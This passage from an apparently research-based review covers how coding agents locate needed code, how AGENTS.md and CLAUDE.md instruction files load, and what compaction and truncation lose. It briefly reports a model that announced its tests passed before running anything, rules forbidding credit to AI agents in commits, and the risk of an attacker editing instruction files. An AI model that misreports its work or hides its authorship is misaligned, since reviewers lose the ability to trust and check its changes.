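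More elaborate harnesses changed the results less than one might expect. With GPT-5 in five different harnesses, file recall ranged from 0.61 to 0.73. OpenHands, which has special tools for navigating files, had the highest recall, but its precision was 0.40, against 0.71 for mini-SWE-agent. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, had the lowest precision (0.34) but resolved the most tasks (51.2%, against 47.2% for mini-SWE-agent), so the irrelevant files evidently didn't hurt its performance much.

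### How agents miss a file

In one *ContextBench* case, an early search result led an agent away from files it needed. The agent, OpenHands, had to fix a bug that made Django ignore time zone settings when a project used several databases. It searched for the name of a database function that exists only in MySQL. The results pointed to Django's MySQL code, so the agent fixed the bug there and never opened the corresponding code for SQLite and Oracle. It had already seen the folders for both in a directory listing. It had even reproduced the bug in SQLite, because MySQL wasn't available in its environment.

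*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 499 runs in which an agent had to locate the files for an issue. The best predictor of an agent's next step was the file paths in the tool output it had just received. Links between files in the code predicted it less well. Agents that work this way are likely to miss a file like the shop's contribution guide, which no search result mentions. The Django case is worse in a way, because the agent had seen the folder names and still didn't follow them up.

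In another case, a Django bug report mentioned a clash between table names. An agent called Agentless picked out ten files, five of them from the folder that defines database models, but missed the separate file of checks that produced the error message. It would have found that file by searching for the error code, E028.

### Right file, missing lines

*SWE-Explore* covers 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten programming languages. For each issue, the agent returns a ranked list of up to five regions, each a file and a range of lines, rather than writing a fix. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all using GPT-5.4. The agents' lists included 64% to 68% of the needed files but only 14% to 19% of the needed lines.

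A perfect list of five regions would contain 95% of the needed lines, so the five-region limit alone doesn't explain the low line recall. The agents returned short regions, typically a function and some surrounding code, while the needed code averages 1,578 lines per issue. CoSIL, a research tool that often returns whole files, reached 79% line recall although it found only 54% of the files.

Claude Code and Codex both clearly found a small bug in scikit-learn, but each missed many of the lines that the benchmark lists as needed. A function that scores how well two groupings of data agree multiplied two large integers, and the result overflowed. The benchmark's list has 26 lines, 21 in the function's file and five in its test file. Claude Code returned regions in both files, so its file recall was 1.0. Those regions contained ten of the 21 lines and all five test-file lines, so its line recall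 was 15/26, or 0.58. The regions totaled 192 lines, so its precision was 0.08 and its F1 was 0.14. Codex returned a much tighter region around the lines that the fix changes, and its line recall was 0.50.

Line recall depends a lot on which lines the benchmark counts as needed. *ContextBench* and *SWE-Explore* both count about four files per task, but *ContextBench* counts only about 460 lines, less than a third of the *SWE-Explore* average. The tasks differ, but part of the reason is probably that agents often print a whole file to look at one function, and *SWE-Explore* counts the whole file as needed if every successful run did that.

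Sometimes, though, the missing lines are ones the agent needs. In a *ContextBench* task from the requests library, Prometheus read the methods that get and set items in a dictionary-like class, but not the method that creates a new instance. Its patch passed the class a kind of input it couldn't accept, and 26 tests failed. Prometheus had opened the right file, so this would still count as a hit in a file-level score.

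Among models in the same harness, GPT-5.4 found 66% of the needed files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 54% and Gemini 3 Pro found 37%. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage because its successful runs helped to define the needed code, but Gemini 3 Pro's successful runs did too, and it came near the bottom.

### Runs that never reach a needed file

Qin and Xie ran three agents on 287 samples and used logs, rather than lists, to check whether any needed file appeared among the files and paths each agent accessed. GPT-5.4-mini in a simple harness accessed no needed files in 35% of samples. Codex accessed none in 27% of samples with GPT-5.4 and 29% with the newer GPT-5.5. The remaining 65% to 73% of samples include those in which the agent found one needed file but missed others, so the share in which it found all of them must be lower.

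These agents only had to select relevant files, and they searched briefly. GPT-5.4-mini read about three files per sample, and Codex accessed about six. An agent that also had to write a fix and run the tests might have noticed its mistake and searched again.

A small follow-up test suggests that stopping early was part of the problem. Qin and Xie varied the files that Codex, with GPT-5.5, started from, then let it search for more. With no starting files, it reached a needed file in 51% of 45 samples and made an average of 3.7 tool calls. With random, irrelevant files, it reached one in 73% of samples and made an average of 8.5 calls. Perhaps the irrelevant files made it obvious that there was more to find. Even when the agent started with the needed files, its final selection had an average F1 of only 0.63. Qin and Xie ran each condition only once per sample, so the exact figures could easily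 shift.

The benchmark includes 50 real issues for which the repository contains nothing to find because the cause lay elsewhere, such as a crash reported to the testing tool pytest that came from a bug in Python itself. Qin and Xie tested whether search tools could handle these cases by returning nothing when their best match scored below a threshold. All three tools they tried did better overall by always returning files. With a threshold, an embedding model correctly returned nothing for 94% of the 50 issues, but it also rejected 62% of the queries that did have an answer. Thresholds appeared to help the keyword tool only when the test also included 32 issues paired with the wrong repository, which are much easier to spot.

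These were simple search tools, and a coding agent can reason about whether a crash comes from somewhere else. But the result shows that a high similarity score is weak evidence that the repository contains the answer. The web framework Gin supplies a quarter of the samples that have an answer, so the benchmark's averages may not hold for other repositories.

### Does finding more lead to better fixes?

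In *ContextBench*, the four models rank in the same order by file recall and by tasks resolved. This is a small sample, and a stronger model could be better at both searching and fixing without one causing the other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the link more directly. For 150 issues, they gave the same agent only the code regions that each search method had returned and asked it to write the patch. The agent fixed 4.7% of the issues when given random regions, 13% to 26% with regions from simple search tools, and 41% to 59% with regions found by other agents. Across all the methods, the correlation between needed files found and issues fixed was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

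Most of that correlation comes from the gap between agents and everything else. It falls to about 0.18 when calculated from the published averages for the nine agents alone. AweAgent's regions included the largest share of needed files (68%) but led to the fewest fixes (41%), while OrcaLoca's included only 13% of the files and led to more fixes (45%). For line recall, the correlation among the nine is about 0.82, but it drops to 0.14 without CoSIL. These calculations are rough because the recall figures cover all 848 issues and the repair rates only 150. Still, they suggest that the benchmark is much better at separating agents from keyword search than at ranking agents against each other.

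Other results are similar. In *Scrouting*, file recall averaged 0.575 on the tasks that the system solved and 0.552 on those it didn't. The difference is tiny, possibly because the coding agent could later find files that the small model had missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search tool that raised recall within the first ten results from 0.120 to 0.272 and precision from 0.095 to 0.313 without improving task outcomes.

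So an agent that finds almost nothing will rarely produce a good fix, but among agents that search reasonably well, a few more points of recall don't predict much about the quality of the fix. One reason is that all these studies judge a fix by whether it passes tests, and an agent can pass without finding all the relevant code, as the agent in the shop did when it missed two of its four files.

### Where the definitions break down

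Two correct patches may need different code. One developer could make `refunds.py` pass the currency of the original payment to `charge`. Another could leave `refunds.py` alone and have `charge` look up the currency whenever the amount is negative, which requires the code that stores payments. *ContextBench* includes a check on 82 tasks that each had two working patches. Tracing the needed code separately for each patch gave sets that overlapped by 95% on average, measured as the code in both sets divided by the code in either. That is reassuring, but the paper describes the patches in each pair as semantically equivalent, and the code needed by patches with different designs, like the two for the shop, could overlap much less.

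An agent's measured recall is too high when the labels omit a needed file that the agent missed. In the worked example, the agent missed only the contribution guide and had a recall of 0.75. If the labels left out the guide, the agent would have read all three labelled files and its recall would be 1.0, even though its code breaks the rule about whole cents. GPT-5's check of the labels wouldn't reveal the omission, because it relies on tests and no test covers that rule.

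Missing labels can also make an agent look wasteful. If the surcharge file had been useful, the agent's precision should have been 0.80 instead of 0.60. Qin and Xie acknowledge that some useful files in their benchmark may be unlabeled, so low precision doesn't prove that an agent wasted effort.

What an agent needs to read also depends on what the model already knows. Django and scikit-learn are public, and models have probably seen much of their code in training. *ContextBench* reports that Devstral 2, in a single reply to a Django issue, wrote out 107 actions, said it had found the bug and announced that the tests passed, all before the harness had run any commands. The researchers suspect that the model had seen the benchmark's tasks in training, although they note that it may also have been a poor fit for the harness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suspect memorization, because on their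 easier issues a model given no code fixed more bugs than one given a quarter of the needed code.

If a model remembers the relevant code correctly, it can write a good fix without reading that code, and its recall will then understate the quality of its work. Memory can also undermine the check on the labels, because GPT-5 might pass the tests with an incomplete set of code by filling in the rest from training. An agent working in a company's private repository has to read the kind of code it might have remembered in Django, so recall measured on public projects may be a poor guide to how well it will do.

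### Newer models and larger changes

In March 2026, *ContextBench*'s leaderboard still listed only its original four models. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reports more recent figures, from tests of 28 combinations of five harnesses and six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the 100 tasks, the agent gets a design proposal of about 5,000 words and has to implement it in a large project such as Kubernetes or the Python interpreter. On average, the projects have 2.4 million lines of code and the developers' own implementation changes 65 files.

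Here, the needed files are the existing files that the developers changed. Agents inspected 46% to 86% of them, depending on the combination. For individual functions, the range was 32% to 83%. Agents edited a smaller share of the needed files, 37% to 65%, so they opened some of them without changing them. Only 16% to 36% of the files that agents inspected were needed by this definition, but that definition counts a file as unnecessary even when an agent was right to read it and leave it unchanged.

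These numbers can't show whether newer models search better than those tested in February, because the tasks involve many times more files and the figures measure what agents inspected, not what they listed afterwards. But strong models from mid-2026 could still leave a good part of the code needed for a large change unexplored, even though they spent about 60% of their steps before the first attempted solution on locating code.

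The best combinations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, completed 14% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues attribute the largest share of failures to missing context from other parts of the project. However, they assign a failure to this category when the submitted change reaches some of the target files and misses others, which is true of almost any unfinished change of this size. This doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the other files or found them and failed to finish the work.

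An experiment with three of the combinations gives better evidence. Peng and colleagues gave the agents the proposal plus a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the developers' solution. The share of completed tasks rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Code with Opus 5, from 3% to 25% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1% to 17% for OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Knowing where to work clearly helped, but the interface descriptions also revealed design decisions, such as which functions to create and what parameters they take, so the gain can't all be due to finding the right files. Even with this help, the best agent failed on about two thirds of the tasks.

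## Instruction files that load automatically

The agent in the shop example never saw the rule about whole cents, because the rule was in `CONTRIBUTING.md` and nothing in its search results led there. If the developers had put the rule in an instruction file, the agent would have had it before its first search. An instruction file is a text file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that the harness adds to the prompt automatically.

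The harness always loads an instruction file, but the agent chooses whether to open a contribution guide, even if the two files contain the same words. Anthropic documents a case where automatic loading and optional reading are easy to confuse. If the shop's `CLAUDE.md` contained the line `@CONTRIBUTING.md`, Claude Code would insert the guide's full text when the session started. If it contained only an instruction to read the guide, Claude would see the text only if it chose to open the file.

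### How the files reach the prompt

Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md` in the folder where the developer starts it and in every folder above that one. It joins the files it finds, outermost first, and adds the result as a user message after the system prompt. Files in lower folders load later. Suppose the shop's payment code were in a folder called `payments/`, which had its own `CLAUDE.md`. If the developer started Claude Code at the top of the repository, that file would load only once Claude read or edited another file in `payments/`. Developers can also write rule files that load when Claude opens a file whose path matches a pattern, such as `payments/**/*.py`.

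Loading rules this way saves space in the prompt, but an agent that doesn't open the payment code won't get the payment rules, even if it is changing other code that should follow them.

Codex, by contrast, assembles its instructions once, at the start of a run, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It reads the developer's personal file, then at most one file from each folder on the path from the top of the repository to the folder where the run started, and skips any folders below that. A run that starts in `payments/` therefore includes the payment rules, but a run that starts at the top doesn't, unless the agent opens the file itself. By default, Codex also stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 8,000 tokens. Because it adds the most general files first, the most specific instructions are the most likely to be left out.

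After compaction, Claude Code rereads the top-level `CLAUDE.md` from disk and puts it back into the context. Files from lower folders and rules tied to a path return only when Claude next opens a file they apply to. In the shop example, if the top-level file had contained a rule about whole cents, that rule would still have been in the context when the agent edited `charge.py`, unlike the text of `test_charge.py`.

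Some instructions load only if they seem useful. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as publishing a release. Claude Code loads it when the developer invokes it or when Claude judges it relevant to the request. Cursor lets developers choose whether a rule loads in every session, for matching files, when someone mentions it, or when the agent decides it applies. With the last option, the agent decides from a short description alone, so it can overlook a rule much as it can overlook a contribution guide.

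### When instructions conflict

Harnesses often load several instruction files, so the same prompt can contain conflicting rules. OpenAI writes that files closer to the working folder override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. Anthropic uses a similar order but warns that Claude may follow either of two conflicting rules. GitHub gives the nearest `AGENTS.md` precedence in Copilot, but its documentation for the command-line version defines no general order and advises developers to avoid conflicts. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* ranks GitHub's instruction formats above `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. Unless the harness leaves out the lower-ranked file, the prompt still contains both rules, and the model may follow the wrong one.

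Tools also differ in which instruction files they read. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` alongside GitHub's own formats. But for Copilot Chat on its website, GitHub lists only its own repository-wide file, plus personal and organization settings.

Support for an instruction file can change with an update. In April 2026, Claude Code read `CLAUDE.md` but not `AGENTS.md`. Since version 2.1.277, released in September, it reads `AGENTS.md` by default if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` in the working folder or any folder above it. A private `CLAUDE.local.md` also counts for this check. If a project keeps its rules in `AGENTS.md` and one developer adds a `CLAUDE.local.md` with a few personal notes, Claude Code stops reading the project's rules for that developer. Developers normally keep this file out of git,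 so the difference isn't visible in the repository.

Harnesses don't always follow their own loading rules either. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor loads all rules from all folders in monorepo*, a user complained that instructions for every part of a large repository were filling the context window. A reply in another thread, *Agents.md isolated within a subdirectory is applied to root?*, mentions a known issue where files in subfolders don't load when they should.

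### What projects put in them

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, across 13 programming languages. On October 16, 2026, 26.3% of them had an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at the top level. Among the 89 repositories with over 100,000 stars, the share was 59.6%. Judging by the files that still exist, about 78% of the repositories with such a file got their first one in 2026.

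The preferred file name has also changed. From January to August 2025, 74% of new adopters started with `CLAUDE.md` alone. Since May 2026, only 17% have, while 60% have started with `AGENTS.md` alone and the rest with both. Where both files exist, `CLAUDE.md` usually just points to `AGENTS.md`. Another 2,566 repositories have only `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code's September update probably changed the instructions it loads in many of them, without anyone editing a file.

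The typical project's instructions are 818 words long. On average, 53% of the statements are rules, 30% are descriptions of the project, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers to other files. The most common subjects for rules are code conventions (74% of repositories), building and running the software (73%) and the agent's workflow and conduct (67%). About half of the repositories have a rule about checking work before calling it finished. These shares are rough because language models sorted the statements by subject. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand, his choice of broad subject matched the model's in only 43% to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

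About three quarters of the directives come without a reason. An agent that reads only "store money as whole cents" has to guess whether the rule also applies to an amount halfway through a currency conversion.

Some of the rules make oversight harder. Of the repositories with rules on commit messages (the notes that accompany each saved change), 7.5% forbid crediting an AI agent. Where crediting is forbidden, reviewers can't use commit messages to tell which changes came from an agent.

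### Common faults

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, catalogued six faults in instruction files. They drew the list from 14 online articles and guides, then looked for the faults in 100 files from popular projects, collected in January 2026. They use the term "smell", which programmers apply to signs of a possible problem.

| Fault | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
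|---|---|---|
| Repeats rules that automatic style checkers already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 | not applicable |
| Includes instructions that only rare tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 28 | 16 |
| Has never changed since its creation | 24 | not applicable |
| Points to another document without explaining its purpose | 16 | 14 |

Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one fault, but the most common one, repeating style rules, mostly wastes space. Dos Santos and colleagues didn't test whether any of the faults made agents perform worse.

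Contradictions are more worrying. In the Inkline project's instruction file, one section assigned new components to `packages/ui/components` and another assigned them to `packages/components`. An agent that follows one section violates the other, and a reviewer who knows only the violated section may think the agent ignored its instructions.

The test for stale files is cruder. It flags any file with only one recorded version, which doesn't show that the contents are wrong. All 24 flagged projects had changed in other ways since creating the file, two of them more than 1,500 times, so some of the instructions were probably out of date. Files that never change may also be less common now, since projects in Zarzycki's census had edited 82% of the instruction sets after creating them.

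Separate files for different agents can also diverge. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in the same repository. In 16% of the pairs, an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. Half of all the pairs came from files that cover different parts of the project, so some of those differences are probably deliberate. But in Dawarich, a location-tracking app, `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` are both at the top level. `AGENTS.md` names Prettier as the tool for checking JavaScript formatting, while `CLAUDE.md` names Biome. Codex and Claude Code could therefore format the same code differently.

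### The ETH Zurich experiment

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, is the most thorough test of whether instruction files help. It compared agents working with no instruction file, with one the agent had generated, and with one the project's developers had written.

They used two sets of Python tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark with 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories. None of these repositories has an instruction file from its developers, so only the first two conditions were possible. For the second set, Gloaguen and colleagues built 138 tasks from real changes to 12 lesser-known repositories that do have such a file. Many of those changes came with poor descriptions and no tests, so a coding agent wrote both, and the researchers checked them by hand. The new tests had to fail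 on the old code and pass with the developers' fix.

Four agent-model pairs attempted each task once per condition: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent generated its files with the setup command its maker recommends.

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to the success rate. Generated files lowered the average rate by half a percentage point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by two points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), with gains for every pair except Claude Code, so they may still have a small benefit.

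The developers' files did perform better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but the difference wouldn't be statistically significant after a standard correction for the study's four comparisons. It is therefore only a weak reason to be wary of generated files.

The files clearly raised costs. On the new tasks, the average cost per task was:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
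|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Averaged over the four pairs, costs were 23% higher with a generated file and 19% higher with the developers' file. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files raised costs by 20%. Much of the increase came from the agents running more tests, searching more and reading more files when they had an instruction file.

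Agents also followed specific instructions in these files. When the file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Projects that mention uv are also the ones that use it, which could explain some of the gap. But on the same tasks, agents also used project-specific tools more often with an instruction file than without one.

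The files didn't help agents find code. Most of the generated files, and 8 of the 12 files written by developers, contained an overview of the repository, which the makers of coding agents often recommend. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed. Instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce that number for any of the four pairs. They increased it for GPT-5.1 mini, because the model used steps to search for the instruction files and reread them even though their text was already in its prompt.

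So agents followed the files' instructions but solved no more tasks. One likely reason is that the researchers wanted tests that any working solution would pass, whether or not it followed the project's conventions. If an instruction file had led the shop's agent to store whole cents, a test suite that only checks dollar charges would have shown no improvement. The models are also already proficient with Python's common tools, so the files might help more in a less familiar language. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for stating unusual practices, and recommend leaving out anything an agent can learn from the repository.

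### Two smaller studies

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a similar experiment with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The experiment had 288 scored runs on 17 tasks from three Python repositories, and Claude Code was tested on 15 of those tasks. The agents got no instructions, the full `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, or a folder of reference pages that they could open when needed.

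| Agent | No instructions | Full file in prompt | Pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences in success rate is statistically significant. Khatri admits a flaw in the third condition. In one repository, the pages contained the same text as `AGENTS.md`, but in the other two they were about 10 and 18 times longer. That condition therefore changed both how the agents got the information and how much of it there was. The comparison between no instructions and the full file doesn't have this problem, but it is small. Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

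The study is more useful for showing how the agents worked. The file for one project, opshin, included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without instructions, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with the page available on demand. Its average time per run fell from about 45 minutes to 34. These results come from only a handful of tasks, and Codex's time didn't change, but such a warning could plausibly help.

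Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a more general saving. They ran Codex, using GPT-5.2-Codex, on 124 small tasks from ten repositories, with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median output fell by 17%. They didn't measure whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

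The two studies that measured correctness found no clear effect, but all three disagree about effort. ETH Zurich found more steps and higher costs, Lulla and colleagues found shorter runs, and Khatri found no overall change for Codex.

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. A run can finish sooner without being cheaper, because an agent's input is far larger than its output and can account for much of the cost. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, the median input rose slightly. The studies also used different files and tasks. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines, and only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a project description.

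The earlier studies may have disagreed because the effect of an instruction file depends on what it asks for. A warning about slow tests saves time, while a request for more thorough testing adds to it. This is still a guess, and when Gloaguen and colleagues removed particular categories of instruction from the generated files, their results didn't change. Khatri suggests that the studies disagreed because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude, but that can't be right, because two of ETH Zurich's four pairs used Codex and both became more expensive.

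### What a reviewer should check

An instruction file affects every later session that loads it. If someone changes the shop's `AGENTS.md` from "run all tests" to "run only the tests for the file you changed", the code stays the same, but an agent that edits `charge.py` may not notice that it has broken refunds. Such an edit deserves the same scrutiny as an edit to code, and an attacker could make one deliberately.

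Instruction files may get too little attention. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical file had only one recorded contributor. Agents also write some of the instructions that later agents follow. In Zarzycki's census, at least 24.5% of the commits that changed these files showed signs of a coding agent. Someone should review those edits especially carefully, because a mistaken conclusion from one session can become a standing rule for the next.

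When reviewing an ordinary code change, it helps to know which instructions the agent had at the time. Suppose the shop's `AGENTS.md` now contains the rule about whole cents. If the rule was already in the agent's prompt, the agent failed to follow it, and the developers may need a test that rejects fractions of a cent. If someone added the rule a day later, the agent may never have had it, and the new line might be enough to prevent the same mistake.

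The repository's history shows which version of the file was committed at the time, but not which version the agent received. Codex keeps the instructions it loaded at the start of a run, so a long session can continue under rules that the project has since replaced. Claude Code can pick up a new version mid-session when it rereads the top-level file after compaction. The starting folder, the version of the harness and the developer's private files also affect what loads. A record made during the session is much more reliable than asking the agent afterwards. Claude Code's `InstructionsLoaded` hook can log which instruction files load, when and why, and OpenAI points developers to Codex's session logs for the same purpose.

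Even a complete log shows only that the instructions were in the prompt. Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as context, not enforced configuration. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points.

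## What happens when context is missing

Instruction files reach the agent without a search. It has to find most of the other context it needs, then keep it until it writes the edit. It can lose a file or a rule at several points along the way, often without any sign that something is missing. The shop could go wrong in all of these ways:

| How the context goes missing | Example from the shop | What the agent gets instead |
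|---|---|---|
| The agent never searches for it | It doesn't look for rules about money | Nothing |
| The search doesn't find it | It searches for "currency", but the guide says "money" | Empty or irrelevant results |
| An ignore rule hides it | Git ignores a generated file that calls `charge` | Results without that file |
| A permission rule blocks it | The developer has denied access to the payment records | Usually an error message |
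| The harness cuts a long result short | `refunds.py` comes late in a long list of matches | Part of the list, usually with a note about the cut |
| Compaction drops it | The summary mentions the tests but not what they check | The summary |
| A subagent leaves it out | A subagent reads `refunds.py` but reports only on `charge.py` | The subagent's answer |
| It was never in the repository | The bank's online documentation forbids fractions of a cent | Nothing |

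An agent can respond to an error message or a notice that text was truncated. An empty search result is harder to interpret, because the code may not exist or the agent may have searched for the wrong term. In most other cases, the agent's context looks complete even though information is missing.

### When a tool result is too long

Harnesses limit how much text one tool call can add to the prompt. If a command's output exceeds the limit, the harness sends the model only part of it, usually with a note that some text was left out. The agent can then run a narrower command to get the rest, or carry on without it.

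*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a Codex run on a Django bug in which a broad keyword search also matched unrelated data files. Codex kept about 40,000 characters of the output and dropped about 3,900 tokens, probably more than a quarter of the total. With a more restricted toolset, the agent searched more narrowly and got 1,514 characters with nothing cut. The agent fixed the bug both times, so the missing text evidently wasn't essential.

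Most tool results are far too short to reach such a cap. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 600 published runs by two open-source agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent. The median result was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the agent and model, and about nine in ten were under 1,260 tokens. The longest was over 33,000 tokens. These sizes don't show how often a cut removes something the agent needs.

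The evidence needed to answer that question is easily lost. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that lowered an agent's output cap from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 tasks. Costs barely changed, but that result doesn't establish that the cap made no difference. The logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody could tell whether any output had reached either cap.

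### What compaction loses

Compaction removes far more text than truncation does. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how it works in Codex, and most popular agents do something similar:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction when the total crosses a threshold, while everything still fits in the window.
2. It sends the whole conversation to a language model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
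3. It replaces the earlier conversation with the summary, and the agent continues from there.

After a compaction, Codex warns the user that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that seven compact their context at a threshold.

Some harnesses then put part of the original text back. Mistral Vibe adds the user's earlier messages to preserve the original goals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads up to five of the files that Claude has read or edited, choosing those modified most recently. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude gets only its path. In the shop, the agent had read `test_charge.py` without changing it. If it had edited five other files earlier in that session, the harness probably wouldn't reread the test file.

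*KVMem* (2026) gives a simple argument for why no summary can be entirely safe. A summary is shorter than the history it replaces, so two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can produce the same summary C:

`C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂`

Suppose the tests require whole cents in one version of the shop and accept fractions in another. The summary of either session might be just "the tests for `charge` pass". If the agent later needs to find out which amounts the tests accept, it can't tell from the summary. A better summary would include that detail, but the model writing it would have to predict that the detail will matter.

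*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which is about stored facts in general and not code, argues that summaries first lose exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to rules. Code depends on all of these. For example, a summary could easily reduce the shop's rule about whole cents to "the guide covers how to store money".

The agent can still reopen a file after compaction if it detects that it needs to. *CliffCompaction* (2026) suggests that a mostly correct summary makes this less likely, because the model proceeds as if it has everything and doesn't go back to the code. This is plausible, but the paper also proposes a rival method that keeps recent text word for word and discards older text. Gemini CLI adds a step in which the model checks whether the summary has lost anything critical. It was the only agent in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code study from April, that checked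 its own summaries.

On average, the losses seem fairly small. Kumar cites a test of AgentDiet, a system that uses a language model to condense tool results. Agents completed 60% of tasks with the best version and 58% when the system deleted the results instead, at nearly the same cost. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) also reports that clearing old tool results works about as well as summarizing them. These comparisons show that summarizing has little advantage over deleting, but not that the lost text was harmless. They also count completed tasks, so they would miss a broken project rule that no test covers.

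A subagent's answer carries a similar risk. The main agent never had the original text, so it has even less evidence that the answer leaves something out.

### Information that was never in the repository

Even a perfect search of the repository won't find information stored elsewhere. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 tasks that test this and other situations most benchmarks leave out. Some tasks depend on code or discussions in another project, some require scientific knowledge, such as quantum physics, and others require the agent to adapt a project to a new version of a library.

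Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 48.5 on average with its normal prompt. When the prompt encouraged it to search the web, it ran about 2.8 times as many searches and its average score rose to 56.7. The gain was largest on the scientific tasks, where the share it solved rose from 42% to 61%.

Access to the web didn't always help. When the researchers added search tools to OpenHands and tested eight models on four kinds of task, scores rose in 20 of the 32 comparisons and fell in 10. Agents sometimes found information that was too general or applied to a different version of the library.

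### Hiding part of the code on purpose

Missing context and failed fixes often occur together, but a hard task can cause both. To isolate the effect of missing code, Zhang and colleagues in *SWE-Explore* showed the agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the core code for each issue, meaning the lines that their benchmark counts as needed. They hid all other files and replaced hidden lines in visible files with blank lines to preserve line numbers. In a second version, they filled the gap with random irrelevant code from the repository.

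They tested two models, GPT-5.4 and the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, on 150 easier issues and 150 harder ones. On the easier issues, the success rate stayed low until half of the core code was visible, then jumped between 50% and 75% visibility. Zhang and colleagues think the agent needs several pieces of code together before it can write a correct fix. In the shop, an agent that sees `charge.py` but not `refunds.py` can add a currency parameter but can't make refunds work.

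Irrelevant code did the most damage when none of the core was visible, lowering the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, and did little harm once at least 75% of the core was visible. On the harder issues, the success rate varied much less with the amount of visible code, probably because many of the fixes were too difficult for the models anyway.

These results seem to contradict Cognition's finding that irrelevant text hurts an agent more than missing text, but Cognition's agent could search again and the one in this experiment couldn't. The irrelevant code here also only replaced the hidden lines, so the agent never had more text than the full core, whereas a long search can leave much more in the context window. When an agent doesn't notice a gap, this experiment is probably the better guide.

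Zhang and colleagues found that models fixed fewer issues when given 25% of the core code than when given none. The drop was larger for the stronger model and disappeared on the harder issues. They suspect memorization, suggesting that a model with no code may write the fix from memory, while a small fragment leads it to reason from incomplete evidence. This explanation is untested, but if an agent correctly edits a file it can't see, its model was probably trained on that file.

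### When the model remembers the repository

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested memorization more directly, using SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from well-known Python projects. First they revealed each issue to a model bit by bit, without any code, and human experts checked whether its replies contained details it hadn't been given. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the issues and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

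They then changed the repositories so that the code looked unfamiliar but worked the same way. They reworded the issue, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without fixing the bug. For the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that working features still worked and the bug remained. The agent was mini-SWE-agent throughout.

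| Model | Original repository | Names changed | All four changes | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
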